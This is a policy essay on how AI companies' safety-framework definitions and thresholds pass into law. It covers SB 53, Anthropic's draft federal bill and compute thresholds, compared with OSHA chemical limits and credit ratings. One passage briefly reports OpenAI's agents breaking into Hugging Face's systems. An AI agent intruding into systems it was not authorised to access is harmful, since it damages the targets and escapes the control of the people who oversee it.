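# When AI law uses definitions and thresholds written by AI companies: legitimacy, justification and revision

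## How a company's definition becomes law

In October 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, confirmed that it had shown congressional offices a draft federal bill on AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if a disaster was both foreseeable and imminent, and would kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. When critics called those figures too high, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied that the threshold came "directly from existing standards in California law". The blogger thezvi reproduced his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

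Governments that regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, often use definitions, risk classes and numbers that also appear in documents by the companies they regulate. Some laws go further and require a company to write its own definitions, then hold the company to them. One is the California law behind Cimino's reply, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that Anthropic had backed the bill that month because, in its view, SB 53 would formalize processes that it and other AI companies already followed. A year later, Anthropic cited state law in defence of its own bill. Neither the endorsement nor the defence shows who first wrote the figure of 50 deaths.

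### What a safety framework contains

Most of the relevant company documents are safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind also has one, called the Frontier Safety Framework.

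All three companies begin with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to severe harm. Google DeepMind staff trace the main foreseeable paths and identify the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to complete one. The company calls that set a Critical Capability Level, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks. The general term is capability threshold, a described ability that triggers extra safeguards when a model reaches it. The company then runs evaluations, tests meant to draw out the most a model can do. If the results suggest that the model has reached the threshold, the company is committed to applying the matching safeguards. These usually include protecting the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) from theft and restricting what users can get the model to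 do.

OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and the company must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI went through the whole sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. In August, the model did well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It moved work on the model into isolated test environments, restricted network access, and paused any activity that did not meet the new security rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*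 announced that the model met the threshold: given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI had introduced the first safeguards some weeks earlier, when it only suspected that the model had reached this level. The company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided what the results meant.

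Anthropic's policy once had a similarly tight link. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version paired each capability level with required mitigations and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists two sets of mitigations for each threshold, in separate columns of a table. One column contains the company's own plans. The other contains its recommendations for the whole industry, which are more demanding and which it does not promise to follow alone. Its reason is a collective action problem: if one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A legislator who wanted to enact "Anthropic's safeguards" would therefore have to choose between the two columns.

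Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds like this one as flexible while the science of risk assessment is young. That flexibility seems reasonable for a company judging its own model, but it will make it harder for a regulator to prove a violation in court, because someone must decide how much help is significant.

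### From voluntary practice to statute

The frameworks were voluntary at first, and they spread fast. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, agreeing to publish a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published theirs. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds and eight contained conditions for halting development. Agreeing to publish a framework is therefore a rather weak commitment to any particular content.

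Legislators adopted the form. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six American state bills with the Seoul commitments, the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, and a model text that Anthropic published for lawmakers. Four measures recurred: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the model's risks, and reducing them. The most demanding state bills failed, including California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice became law. CSIS describes the process as a coevolution of governments and companies, and suspects that the Seoul text came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies that signed it.

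### Three things a law can take over

It helps to be exact about what moves from one document to another, because the word "threshold" covers several different things.

A scope rule determines whom a law covers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, the June 2026 proposal behind its draft bill, would cover a company only if it develops very large models and has either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Many American bills also use a compute threshold, which covers a model if its training compute (the total number of arithmetic steps used to train it) exceeds a set amount. An auditor can check a scope rule against accounts and training records without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

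Legislators use a harm threshold to define how much harm an event must cause to count as a catastrophe. CSIS found that current American bills set the threshold somewhere above 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. Applying a harm threshold requires counting the deaths and damage after an event or forecasting them beforehand.

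A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet done it. An incident in July 2026 shows how this differs from a harm threshold. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in showed an alarming ability but caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and thezvi objects that it would not trigger thresholds of that size, though any reasonable person would want it reported.

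SB 53 contains all three in a single provision. A "large frontier developer" must publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The legislature defined which developers are large and which risks are catastrophic, but left the capability thresholds to the company. Whether AI companies "wrote" SB 53 is therefore three questions, and their answers may well differ.

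### The routes

A private definition can gain legal force in several ways, and they differ most in what happens when the private author has second thoughts.

| Route | Example | Effect of a later change by the private author |
|---|---|---|
| Copying words into a statute | Anthropic's draft would put California's harm figures into federal law (here the words come from a statute and pass through a company) | None, until the legislature amends its own text |
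| Static adoption | In 1971 the US workplace safety agency took over chemical exposure limits that a private association had published in 1968 | None; the old limits stay in force |
| Dynamic adoption | US financial rules tied what some institutions could hold to the current ratings of private credit agencies | The legal position changes with the rating |
| A duty to write and follow one's own rules | SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it | The company's own duties change, within limits in the statute |
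| A code that counts as evidence of compliance | Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they meet the AI Act | Signatories can revise the risk tiers they define under the code; the code itself stays as it is |
| A company drafting the bill | Anthropic gave congressional offices a draft in 2026 | The company can revise its draft freely, but has no such power over an enacted law |

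Under static adoption, a law takes over a private text as it stood on one date. Under dynamic adoption, the law gives effect to the text as its author changes it over time. The choice matters more because safety frameworks change often. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The May 2026 version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). If a statute had statically adopted the February text, the definition in force in June would have been one that Anthropic had already replaced. Under dynamic adoption, the legal definition would have changed when Anthropic revised its policy, without a vote by legislators.

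In August 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra might be at the Critical level. The same month, it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. There are good reasons to revise a three-year-old text when models begin to reach its upper levels, and OpenAI presented the wider changes as a tightening. But a regulator under dynamic adoption would have had to trust that account, because OpenAI was rewriting the standard it was being tested against.

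A legal duty for companies to write and follow their own rules resembles dynamic adoption, because a company that edits its rules also changes what the law requires of it. But each developer binds only itself, so two developers with equally capable models can face different legal duties if one writes stricter rules. This gives the more cautious company some reason to promise less.

Company drafting is in one respect the most open route, because everyone can see who wrote the text once it is public. Anthropic's draft bill became public through a leak, and by 20 October the company had said it would revise the bill after criticism from safety advocates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline of further legislation, including safety thresholds that companies would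 have to meet before advancing their models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Who decided, and why there?

People who object to a borrowed definition are often making two complaints at once, one about legitimacy and one about justification. A rule is legitimate if the people it binds or leaves at risk have good reason to accept the authority of whoever made it. Its justification is the reasons and evidence for drawing the line in one place rather than another.

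A threshold can be legitimate or justified without being both. A company that has run the experiments may know better than any legislator how much a model helps a novice, and may set the threshold in the right place, but the people at risk had no say in it. An elected legislature has the authority that the company lacks, but it can enact a number without giving any reason for it. thezvi calls the harm thresholds a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. That may be true, and it would explain how legislators arrived at 50 deaths, but it isn't evidence that 50 is a better threshold than 10 or 500.

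Cimino's defence of the draft has the same gap. He appealed to the authority of California's legislature by citing its law, but this gives the draft only limited legitimacy, because a federal law would also bind people in other states, who had no vote for that legislature. He gave no reason for the number, and in the same statement he conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". Problems of justification and legitimacy also need different remedies. Better evidence can correct a badly placed threshold, but it cannot give a private company public authority. Anthropic accepts something like this in its own policy, where it writes that it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough.

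### Resemblance and borrowing

Similar wording is weak evidence about where a definition came from. Anthropic's threshold for known biological weapons refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's refers to anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and the threshold of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience. One company may have copied another. It is just as possible that all three consulted the same small group of biosecurity experts, or that they arrived at similar descriptions independently because they were all worried about amateurs.

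A company paper and a state law may also contain the same compute threshold because both took it from the federal government. CSIS traces the thresholds in American state bills to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. Publication dates do not always show which text influenced the other. Anthropic published its model text for lawmakers while the main state bills were under discussion, and meant it to influence them, but ideas could have passed both ways within the same few weeks.

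Politico noticed that the October draft mirrored language in California laws, including SB 53, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Cimino's statement is stronger evidence of borrowing than this resemblance, because in it the organisation that wrote the later text named its source. Committee records, dated drafts and testimony from the drafters can also document borrowing. GovAI's broader claim, that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, is plausible for the general form of those laws. It does not establish who first wrote any particular number or how that number reached the statute.

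In at least one case, a company has kept its own definition separate from the legal one. Anthropic's safety policy uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition there and addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. Its policy therefore does not define catastrophe by the figure of 50 deaths in the company's draft bill.

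Five questions can be put to any definition that appears both in a company's document and in a law:

1. Who wrote it first, and what documents show how it reached the law?
2. What reason did the people who adopted it give for drawing the line there?
3. What has to be true about AI models, or about the people who might misuse them, for the line to be in a sensible place?
4. Who can change it, by what procedure, and does a change by the private author alter anyone's legal duties?
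5. What happened after adoption: did the definition ever trigger anything, and did anyone revise it when it failed to?

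## Two precedents outside AI: workplace chemical limits and credit ratings

American regulators adopted private definitions long before anyone regulated AI, and two of those cases have lasted about half a century. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, adopted a 1968 list of chemical limits statically, so later changes to the list did not automatically change the law. Financial regulators adopted credit ratings dynamically from 1975, which meant their rules used the current ratings as the rating agencies updated them.

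### How the hygienists set a limit

An exposure limit caps the concentration of a substance in the air that a worker breathes, often measured in parts per million (ppm). Most limits apply to the average over an eight-hour shift. OSHA's *Air Contaminants* (1993) gives the example of a substance with a limit of 100 ppm and a worker who spends two hours at 150 ppm, two at 75 and four at 50. The average, weighted by time, is 81.25 ppm, which is legal even though the worker spent a quarter of the shift above 100. Some substances also have a ceiling that exposure must never exceed.

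The 1968 list came from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), whose members study and control hazards at work. Despite its name, it has no formal tie to the government. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines a threshold limit value, its term for a recommended limit, as a level at which "nearly all workers" could breathe the substance every day over a working lifetime without adverse health effects.

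The committee that set these values had little information of its own. According to Castleman and Ziem's *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (1988), no federal agency regulated hazards in general industry before 1971, and university researchers depended on companies for money and access. Most of the data on exposure and illness belonged to the companies, which had no duty to share it. In 1964 the committee's chairman, government toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, began announcing proposed changes in advance to prompt companies to send evidence. Company data led to nine of that year's 23 additions. But five years later he still called the chemical industry's contribution on new substances "pathetic".

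Castleman and Ziem, both independent consultants in occupational health, read the 1986 edition of the committee's documentation, which gives the grounds for each limit. They judged that unpublished company communications had been important for 89 substances, and found that the committee had cited only such communications for another 15. Together, these 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the committee's list. Castleman and Ziem acknowledged that the count of 89 involved judgment and that other experts would have chosen a slightly different set of substances.

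Castleman and Ziem then tried to obtain the unpublished material and found written copies of far less than half of it. According to the documentation, many years of observation in the industry had revealed no adverse effects from zinc stearate, a powder used in rubber manufacture. B.F. Goodrich, the source of that statement, replied that it had discarded the correspondence and that nobody had done an organized study of the workers. For another chemical, the documentation cited a DuPont experiment in which none of six rats died. According to DuPont's own report, all six had developed testicular atrophy. Castleman and Ziem could not establish whether the committee ever learned about the atrophy.

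Toxicologists from Dow also joined the committee as liaison members or consultants from 1970, and a DuPont hygienist followed in 1972. According to the minutes, they took primary responsibility for the documentation on their own employers' products, including Dow's pesticide Dursban and DuPont's Lannate. Hervey Elkins, a longtime committee member, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits well above the levels their companies used in their own plants.

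Most of this evidence concerns lists later than the one OSHA adopted, the 1968 edition, which the committee had finished before the Dow and DuPont staff arrived. But Dow had already sent unpublished data on at least five to ten products during the 1960s. Castleman and Ziem (1994), in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, also quote a 1966 DuPont memo about the importance of reporting data to the committee, particularly where the company thought a limit was too low. The memo shows that DuPont wanted to influence the limits, but not that it succeeded.

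The record for arsenic is fuller. The committee raised its limit from 100 to 500 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1948, the same year that two researchers published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer at a factory making an arsenic compound. It gave no reason at the time. When it first published its documentation in 1962, it supported the limit with a smelting company's experience, which the company's medical director had reported in confidence. The limit became federal law in 1971, and OSHA lowered it to 10 micrograms in 1978.

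### Checking the limits against their own evidence

Castleman and Ziem had asked who supplied the evidence for the limits. In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked whether that evidence supported the limits, using the published studies of human exposure that the committee cited in 1976. They kept the studies that recorded both how much of a substance people had breathed and how many had suffered the effect in question, which covered 158 groups of people and 70 substances.

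Among those exposed at or below the limit, 17 per cent were affected. For irritants alone, 93 of 174 people were affected. A similar search of the 1986 documentation gave 14 per cent. For acetaldehyde, for example, the committee recommended a limit of 100 ppm to prevent excessive eye irritation, but cited an experiment in which most of the 12 volunteers had irritated eyes at 50 ppm and several objected strenuously at 25 ppm.

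These percentages are rough. The typical group had about ten people, and some of the effects were mild, such as finding a smell objectionable. One group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl makes up more than two fifths of the 1976 total, and 50 of them were affected. Without that group, the share affected would rise from 17 to about 27 per cent. Both figures are hard to reconcile with "nearly all workers".

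Roach and Rappaport also found that, in the 1976 data, how far an exposure lay above or below the limit explained almost none of the variation in how many people were affected. The limits did correlate with the exposures that the cited studies had found in workplaces and test chambers, and by 1986 this relationship explained 61 per cent of the variation in the limits. Roach and Rappaport inferred that the committee had tended to recommend levels that industry could already achieve. The correlation alone can't establish that, since factories would probably keep a very poisonous substance at low concentrations anyway, and the committee would give it a low limit for the same reason. But the inference is more convincing because Stokinger had written in 1968 that industrial experience yielded "realistic" limits and avoided "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

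The committee's past and serving chairmen disagreed about how much of this criticism was fair. In 1988, Stokinger defended the limits, maintaining that in more than 40 years no one kept at or below them had suffered serious health effects. Ernest Mastromatteo, then the chairman, described the limits as health-based recommendations, each with a published justification, though he said they might not protect some unusually susceptible workers. Elkins, a former chairman, answered Castleman and Ziem by hinting at "chicanery" among industry consultants. The committee did publish its justifications, as Mastromatteo said, but some relied on company reports that no outsider could read.

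ACGIH also answers, in a statement that OSHA reproduces on its website, that it considers only health, not cost or technical feasibility, and does not intend its values as legal standards. It doesn't think a government should adopt them without separately analyzing those other factors. The claim about considering only health is hard to reconcile with Stokinger's remarks, at least for the older limits. The warning about legal use is more convincing, because Congress had allowed OSHA to skip that analysis.

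### From a private list to federal law

The Labor Department first applied ACGIH's 1968 values to companies with government contracts, under the Walsh-Healey Act. When Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, section 6(a) gave the new agency, OSHA, two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus" standards without a public hearing or comment period. OSHA adopted about 425 limits this way, according to the court opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (Justia). Most came from ACGIH and some from the American Standards Association.

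In August 1971 the government reissued the rule. The new text printed the numbers in tables and no longer referred to any ACGIH publication, according to *Senco Products, Inc*, a decision by OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over OSHA citations.

Congress wanted protection quickly, and the short procedure provided it. But OSHA never had to explain why a particular chemical should have a limit of 40 ppm rather than 20. To change a limit later, the agency had to use section 6(b), which requires public notice, a chance to comment, a hearing if anyone asks for one, and substantial evidence for the result. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court added that OSHA must first find that existing exposure creates a significant risk to health. By 1988 the agency had completed standards for only 24 individual substances.

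OSHA calculated that at this pace it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use. In June 1988 it proposed to deal with more than 400 substances at once. It chose substances for which ACGIH recommended a limit and the law had either none or a weaker one. The final rule, issued in January 1989, covered 428 substances, lowering 212 limits and creating 164 new ones. The court counted the other 52 as unchanged; OSHA later counted 51 unchanged and one, for carbon dioxide, raised. About nine in ten of the final limits were identical to ACGIH's. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

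Industry groups sued because they thought OSHA had not justified the limits. The AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, sued because it thought the same hurried procedure had left workers underprotected. In July 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with both about the procedure and struck down the entire rule.

### What the court required

The judges did not object to OSHA's use of a private list. OSHA could combine many substances in one rule, use ACGIH's recommendations to decide which to include, and rely on ACGIH's advice and documentation as it might on any consultant's. But it could not substitute ACGIH's conclusions for the findings that the statute required OSHA to make. ACGIH did not always apply the statute's criteria. It explained in its introduction that some limits protected health while others aimed only at reasonable freedom from irritation or nuisance.

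The court therefore asked whether OSHA had justified each of the 428 limits individually. For most of them, OSHA had summarized some studies and then announced that the new limit would reduce a significant risk. It had not estimated that risk or explained why the studies supported that number. Its limit for bismuth telluride appeared to rest on a single study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no study for its limit on aluminium welding fumes. It also set some limits below the levels known to cause harm, as a margin of safety, without explaining how it had chosen the margin.

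Some limits looked too weak. OSHA admitted that its limit for vinyl bromide, a carcinogen, would still leave 40 extra deaths per 1,000 workers exposed over their working lives, and said it had lacked the time and resources to study the substance in detail.

The law also required OSHA to show that each affected industry could afford the new limits and had the technology to meet them. For perchloroethylene, the main dry-cleaning solvent, the agency had compared dry cleaners' costs with the sales and profits of the whole personal services sector, which included funeral homes and barber shops. The comparison made the burden on dry cleaners look much smaller than it was.

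The judges accepted that OSHA had meant well and that a detailed analysis of 428 substances might have been impossible in the time it had set itself. They wrote that if the agency wanted a quicker method, it would have to ask Congress to amend the statute. They had good reason to demand explanations, because a regulator that can't say why it chose a limit can't show that the limit protects anyone, and outsiders can't find its mistakes.

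The result was still perverse. OSHA had failed to justify the new limits, so employers went back to the 1971 limits, which OSHA had never had to justify. OSHA stopped enforcing the stricter limits in March 1993. In its notice restoring the old tables three months later, it wrote that many of the old limits were out of date and did not protect workers well enough. Margaret Seminario of the AFL-CIO told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court should have kept the limits nobody had challenged and sent only the disputed ones back to OSHA.

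### The limits today

OSHA's workplace limits covered fewer than 500 chemicals in 2015, and 95 per cent of those limits had not changed since 1971, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). OSHA now lists only 16 agents for which it has issued new limits through the full procedure since 1970. One of these is hexavalent chromium, a metal compound. Its 1971 limit was based on a recommendation that was already 30 years old, according to Safety+Health's *Reaching the limit on PELs*. OSHA revised the limit in 2006, after petitions, lawsuits and a court order.

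An old limit is not necessarily a bad one. When OSHA prepared its 1989 rule, it left out 168 of the substances in its tables because ACGIH recommended nothing new or stricter for them. But it proposed stricter limits for more than 260 others.

Acetonitrile is a solvent common in chemical laboratories. OSHA's 1971 limit of 40 ppm still applies, while both ACGIH and the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal research body that advises OSHA, recommend 20 ppm, according to EHS Today's *With New Web Resources, OSHA Acknowledges That Its Chemical Exposure Limits Don't*. Suppose a technician spends four hours at 50 ppm and four at 20. The average is 35 ppm, which is legal but 1.75 times the recommended maximum. In the data that Roach and Rappaport compiled, one of three people exposed to acetonitrile at exactly the 1976 limit was affected. Three people are far too few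 to set a limit, but the committee had little other data on human exposure.

OSHA has partly worked around the problem by printing its own limits beside stricter recommendations and advising employers to consider using the stricter ones. States that run their own workplace safety programmes can also set stricter limits, and California enforces an extensive list. Federal rules require safety data sheets, the documents that accompany hazardous chemicals, to show ACGIH's value alongside OSHA's. ACGIH's revisions therefore change what suppliers must disclose, but they don't change the legal limits on workers' exposure. If the law simply required compliance with the latest edition of ACGIH's list, workers might have to pay to read their own protections, because ACGIH holds the copyright and sells the list.

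### When a rating carries legal force

Financial regulators avoided relying on outdated numbers by referring to credit ratings, which private agencies kept up to date. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale that runs down from AAA. Bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s, but the modern system dates from 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote ratings into its net capital rule, which requires securities brokers to keep a minimum amount of liquid assets.

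To calculate the cushion, a broker marks down the value of each security it holds. The SEC allowed a smaller markdown for bonds that at least two "nationally recognized" agencies had rated in their top four categories, known as investment grade. By the 2008 financial crisis, the markdown on these bonds was 2 to 9 per cent, depending on when they fell due, compared with 15 per cent for most lower-rated bonds. If the agencies downgraded $10 million of long-dated bonds below investment grade, the broker's markdown rose from $900,000 to $1.5 million without any change to the rule or any decision by a public official.

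The steps between ratings were larger for banks. Under a 2001 rule, US regulators multiplied the standard capital requirement of 8 per cent by a weight that depended on the rating. A mortgage security rated AAA or AA had a weight of 20 per cent, so a bank needed $1.60 of its own capital for every $100 of the security it held. At BB, the weight was 200 per cent and the bank needed $16. A bank therefore benefited financially from a high rating even if it didn't believe the rating was accurate.

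The rating agencies originally sold their opinions to investors. Around 1970 they began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and those companies could go to another agency if they disliked a rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crash, reported in 2011 that Moody's revenue from rating complex securities had grown from $199 million in 2000 to $887 million in 2006, by then 44 per cent of its total. A 2006 law gave the SEC power to register and inspect agencies but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

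Many of these complex securities were claims on pools of home loans. The agencies rated the senior portion AAA because its investors would lose money only after everyone below them had lost theirs. Their models underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission. Regulated institutions that had bought these securities for their safety needed more capital or had to find buyers, at the same time as many others.

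Ospina and Uhlig, in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), found that AAA-rated private mortgage securities had lost an average of only 2.3 per cent by the end of 2013, which is poor for the safest grade but far from a collapse. Their figures exclude the securities that banks assembled from the riskier portions of other mortgage deals, where AAA ratings failed much more badly. Even so, much of the damage in 2007 and 2008 came from the speed of the downgrades and the number of institutions that had relied on the same few agencies' ratings.

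### Taking the ratings out

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, gave federal agencies a year to review their regulations. Each agency had to "remove any reference to or requirement of reliance on credit ratings" and substitute whatever standard of creditworthiness it considered appropriate.

Regulators often handed the judgment about credit risk to the regulated firm. Since 2012, national banks have had to decide for themselves whether a bond's issuer has adequate capacity to meet its commitments. The SEC now lets a broker apply smaller markdowns to a bond if the broker's own written procedures show that it carries minimal credit risk. Banks and brokers may still consult ratings, but a rating alone is no longer sufficient. For mortgage securities, bank regulators introduced a formula that takes account of how many of the underlying loans are in arrears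 and how much loss other investors would absorb first, both of which an examiner can check. For ordinary corporate loans, US regulators mostly used one weight for every borrower. Rating agencies cannot influence that weight, but it treats strong and weak companies alike.

It is hard to say whether this works better, because nothing since has tested mortgage ratings as severely as the 2007 downturn did. The new rules did end the automatic link between a downgrade and a federal capital requirement. They also let a broker judge bonds even though it benefits from a smaller markdown on them, so the conflict of interest moved to the broker. The agencies remain central to the market, and issuers still pay them. The Federal Reserve went back to private ratings in 2020, when it set up an emergency programme to buy corporate bonds and needed a quick test of which companies were sound. It generally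 required an investment-grade rating as of 22 March that year. It fixed the date so that a later downgrade would not automatically exclude a company, which could still qualify if its rating had not fallen too far.

### What carries over to AI

OSHA knew exactly what its chemical limits were and that many were too high, but it could hardly change them. Credit ratings changed without any action by financial regulators, but the SEC had no authority to correct a bad one. The chemical limits became outdated partly because Congress had made them much easier to adopt than to amend. A legislature would do the same with an AI company's threshold if it copied the threshold into a statute without recording any reasons and then demanded a full justification for each later change.

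AI law differs from both precedents in who writes the definitions. ACGIH was not one of the chemical producers OSHA regulated, though companies influenced its limits through data and seats on its committee. Rating agencies had a more direct financial interest, but they too judged other firms' products. An AI developer that sets its own capability thresholds under California's SB 53 is closer to a chemical plant setting the exposure limit for its own workers, or a company rating its own bonds. Outsiders can at least see the developer's conflict of interest, whereas Castleman and Ziem had to search old committee minutes to find ACGIH's.

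AI regulators have an easier task than OSHA did in one respect. OSHA lost in court because it tried to justify 428 limits together. A typical safety framework contains perhaps a dozen capability thresholds, so an agency could examine each one separately.

Chemical exposure and the accuracy of credit ratings are easier to measure than the dangers of an AI model. An inspector with an air sampler can find out whether a workshop exceeds 40 ppm, and investors can eventually compare thousands of ratings with the defaults that followed. Nobody has an instrument that measures whether a model would "significantly help" someone make a weapon, and regulators should not wait for a long record of disasters to learn which thresholds were wrong. AI models also keep changing, whereas acetonitrile is as poisonous as it was in 1968 and only knowledge of its effects has changed. An AI threshold that was well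 placed when it was adopted can therefore become a poor one within months.

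## Training-compute thresholds in the United States and the European Union

Most laws on frontier models use one of two compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses 10^25, a tenth as much.

Under the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), a company that crossed the American threshold had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The European threshold has heavier consequences. Article 51(2) presumes that a model above it poses "systemic risk", and Article 55(1) then puts stricter requirements on the developer, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains. The developer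 must assess and reduce the risks, test the model, secure it and report serious incidents.

### Counting the operations

One FLOP is a single calculation with two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Developers can estimate the total for a training run from the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

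For every token, the model makes a prediction, which takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works backwards to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This amount of compute is almost four times the European threshold and less than two fifths of the American one. To reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, the developer would have to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

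People often confuse this total with a speed. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) described the American threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a similar error. The order did set a speed threshold for computing clusters, whose owners had to report any that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would need a million seconds, about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

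The formula also needs care with newer designs. A "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, so the formula should include only those. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns more generally that it remains unclear how to measure compute across different types of system.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated the cost of a training run at each threshold in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed that a company rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and ran them at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He added half again for bugs and failed attempts, which gave $104 million for the American threshold and $10.4 million for the European one. He thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single run but many had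 spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected.

### Where 10^26 came from

In April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, told a Senate subcommittee that companies should have to report large training runs. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, and suggested a threshold of 10^27 "bit operations", a smaller unit than a FLOP. He gave no conversion, but if a calculation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, his figure comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six months later Biden's order used the same Act to demand reports on training runs and computing clusters, though with a different threshold.

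In July, the figure of 10^26 FLOP appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Cohere's research lab, as well as people from universities, think tanks and a law firm. In an appendix on possible legal definitions, they wrote that a regulator could cover any broadly capable model trained with more than some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. A page later, they suggested exempting models below the same figure so that small companies and academics could be sure the rules did not apply to them.

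They did not recommend the number, writing that they had no definite recommendation and that none of their approaches was fully satisfying. They added that being listed as an author did not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by an employer. They also did not explain why they had picked 10^26 over a neighbouring figure. In a footnote, they estimated that a training run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more. Elsewhere they counted the high price of compute as an advantage, because a developer who can afford that much can probably also afford to comply.

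The general idea had many supporters by then. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) cites a July 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and colleagues for a national registry of large models, and an October paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on customer checks by companies that rent out computing power. AI labs also supported a threshold.

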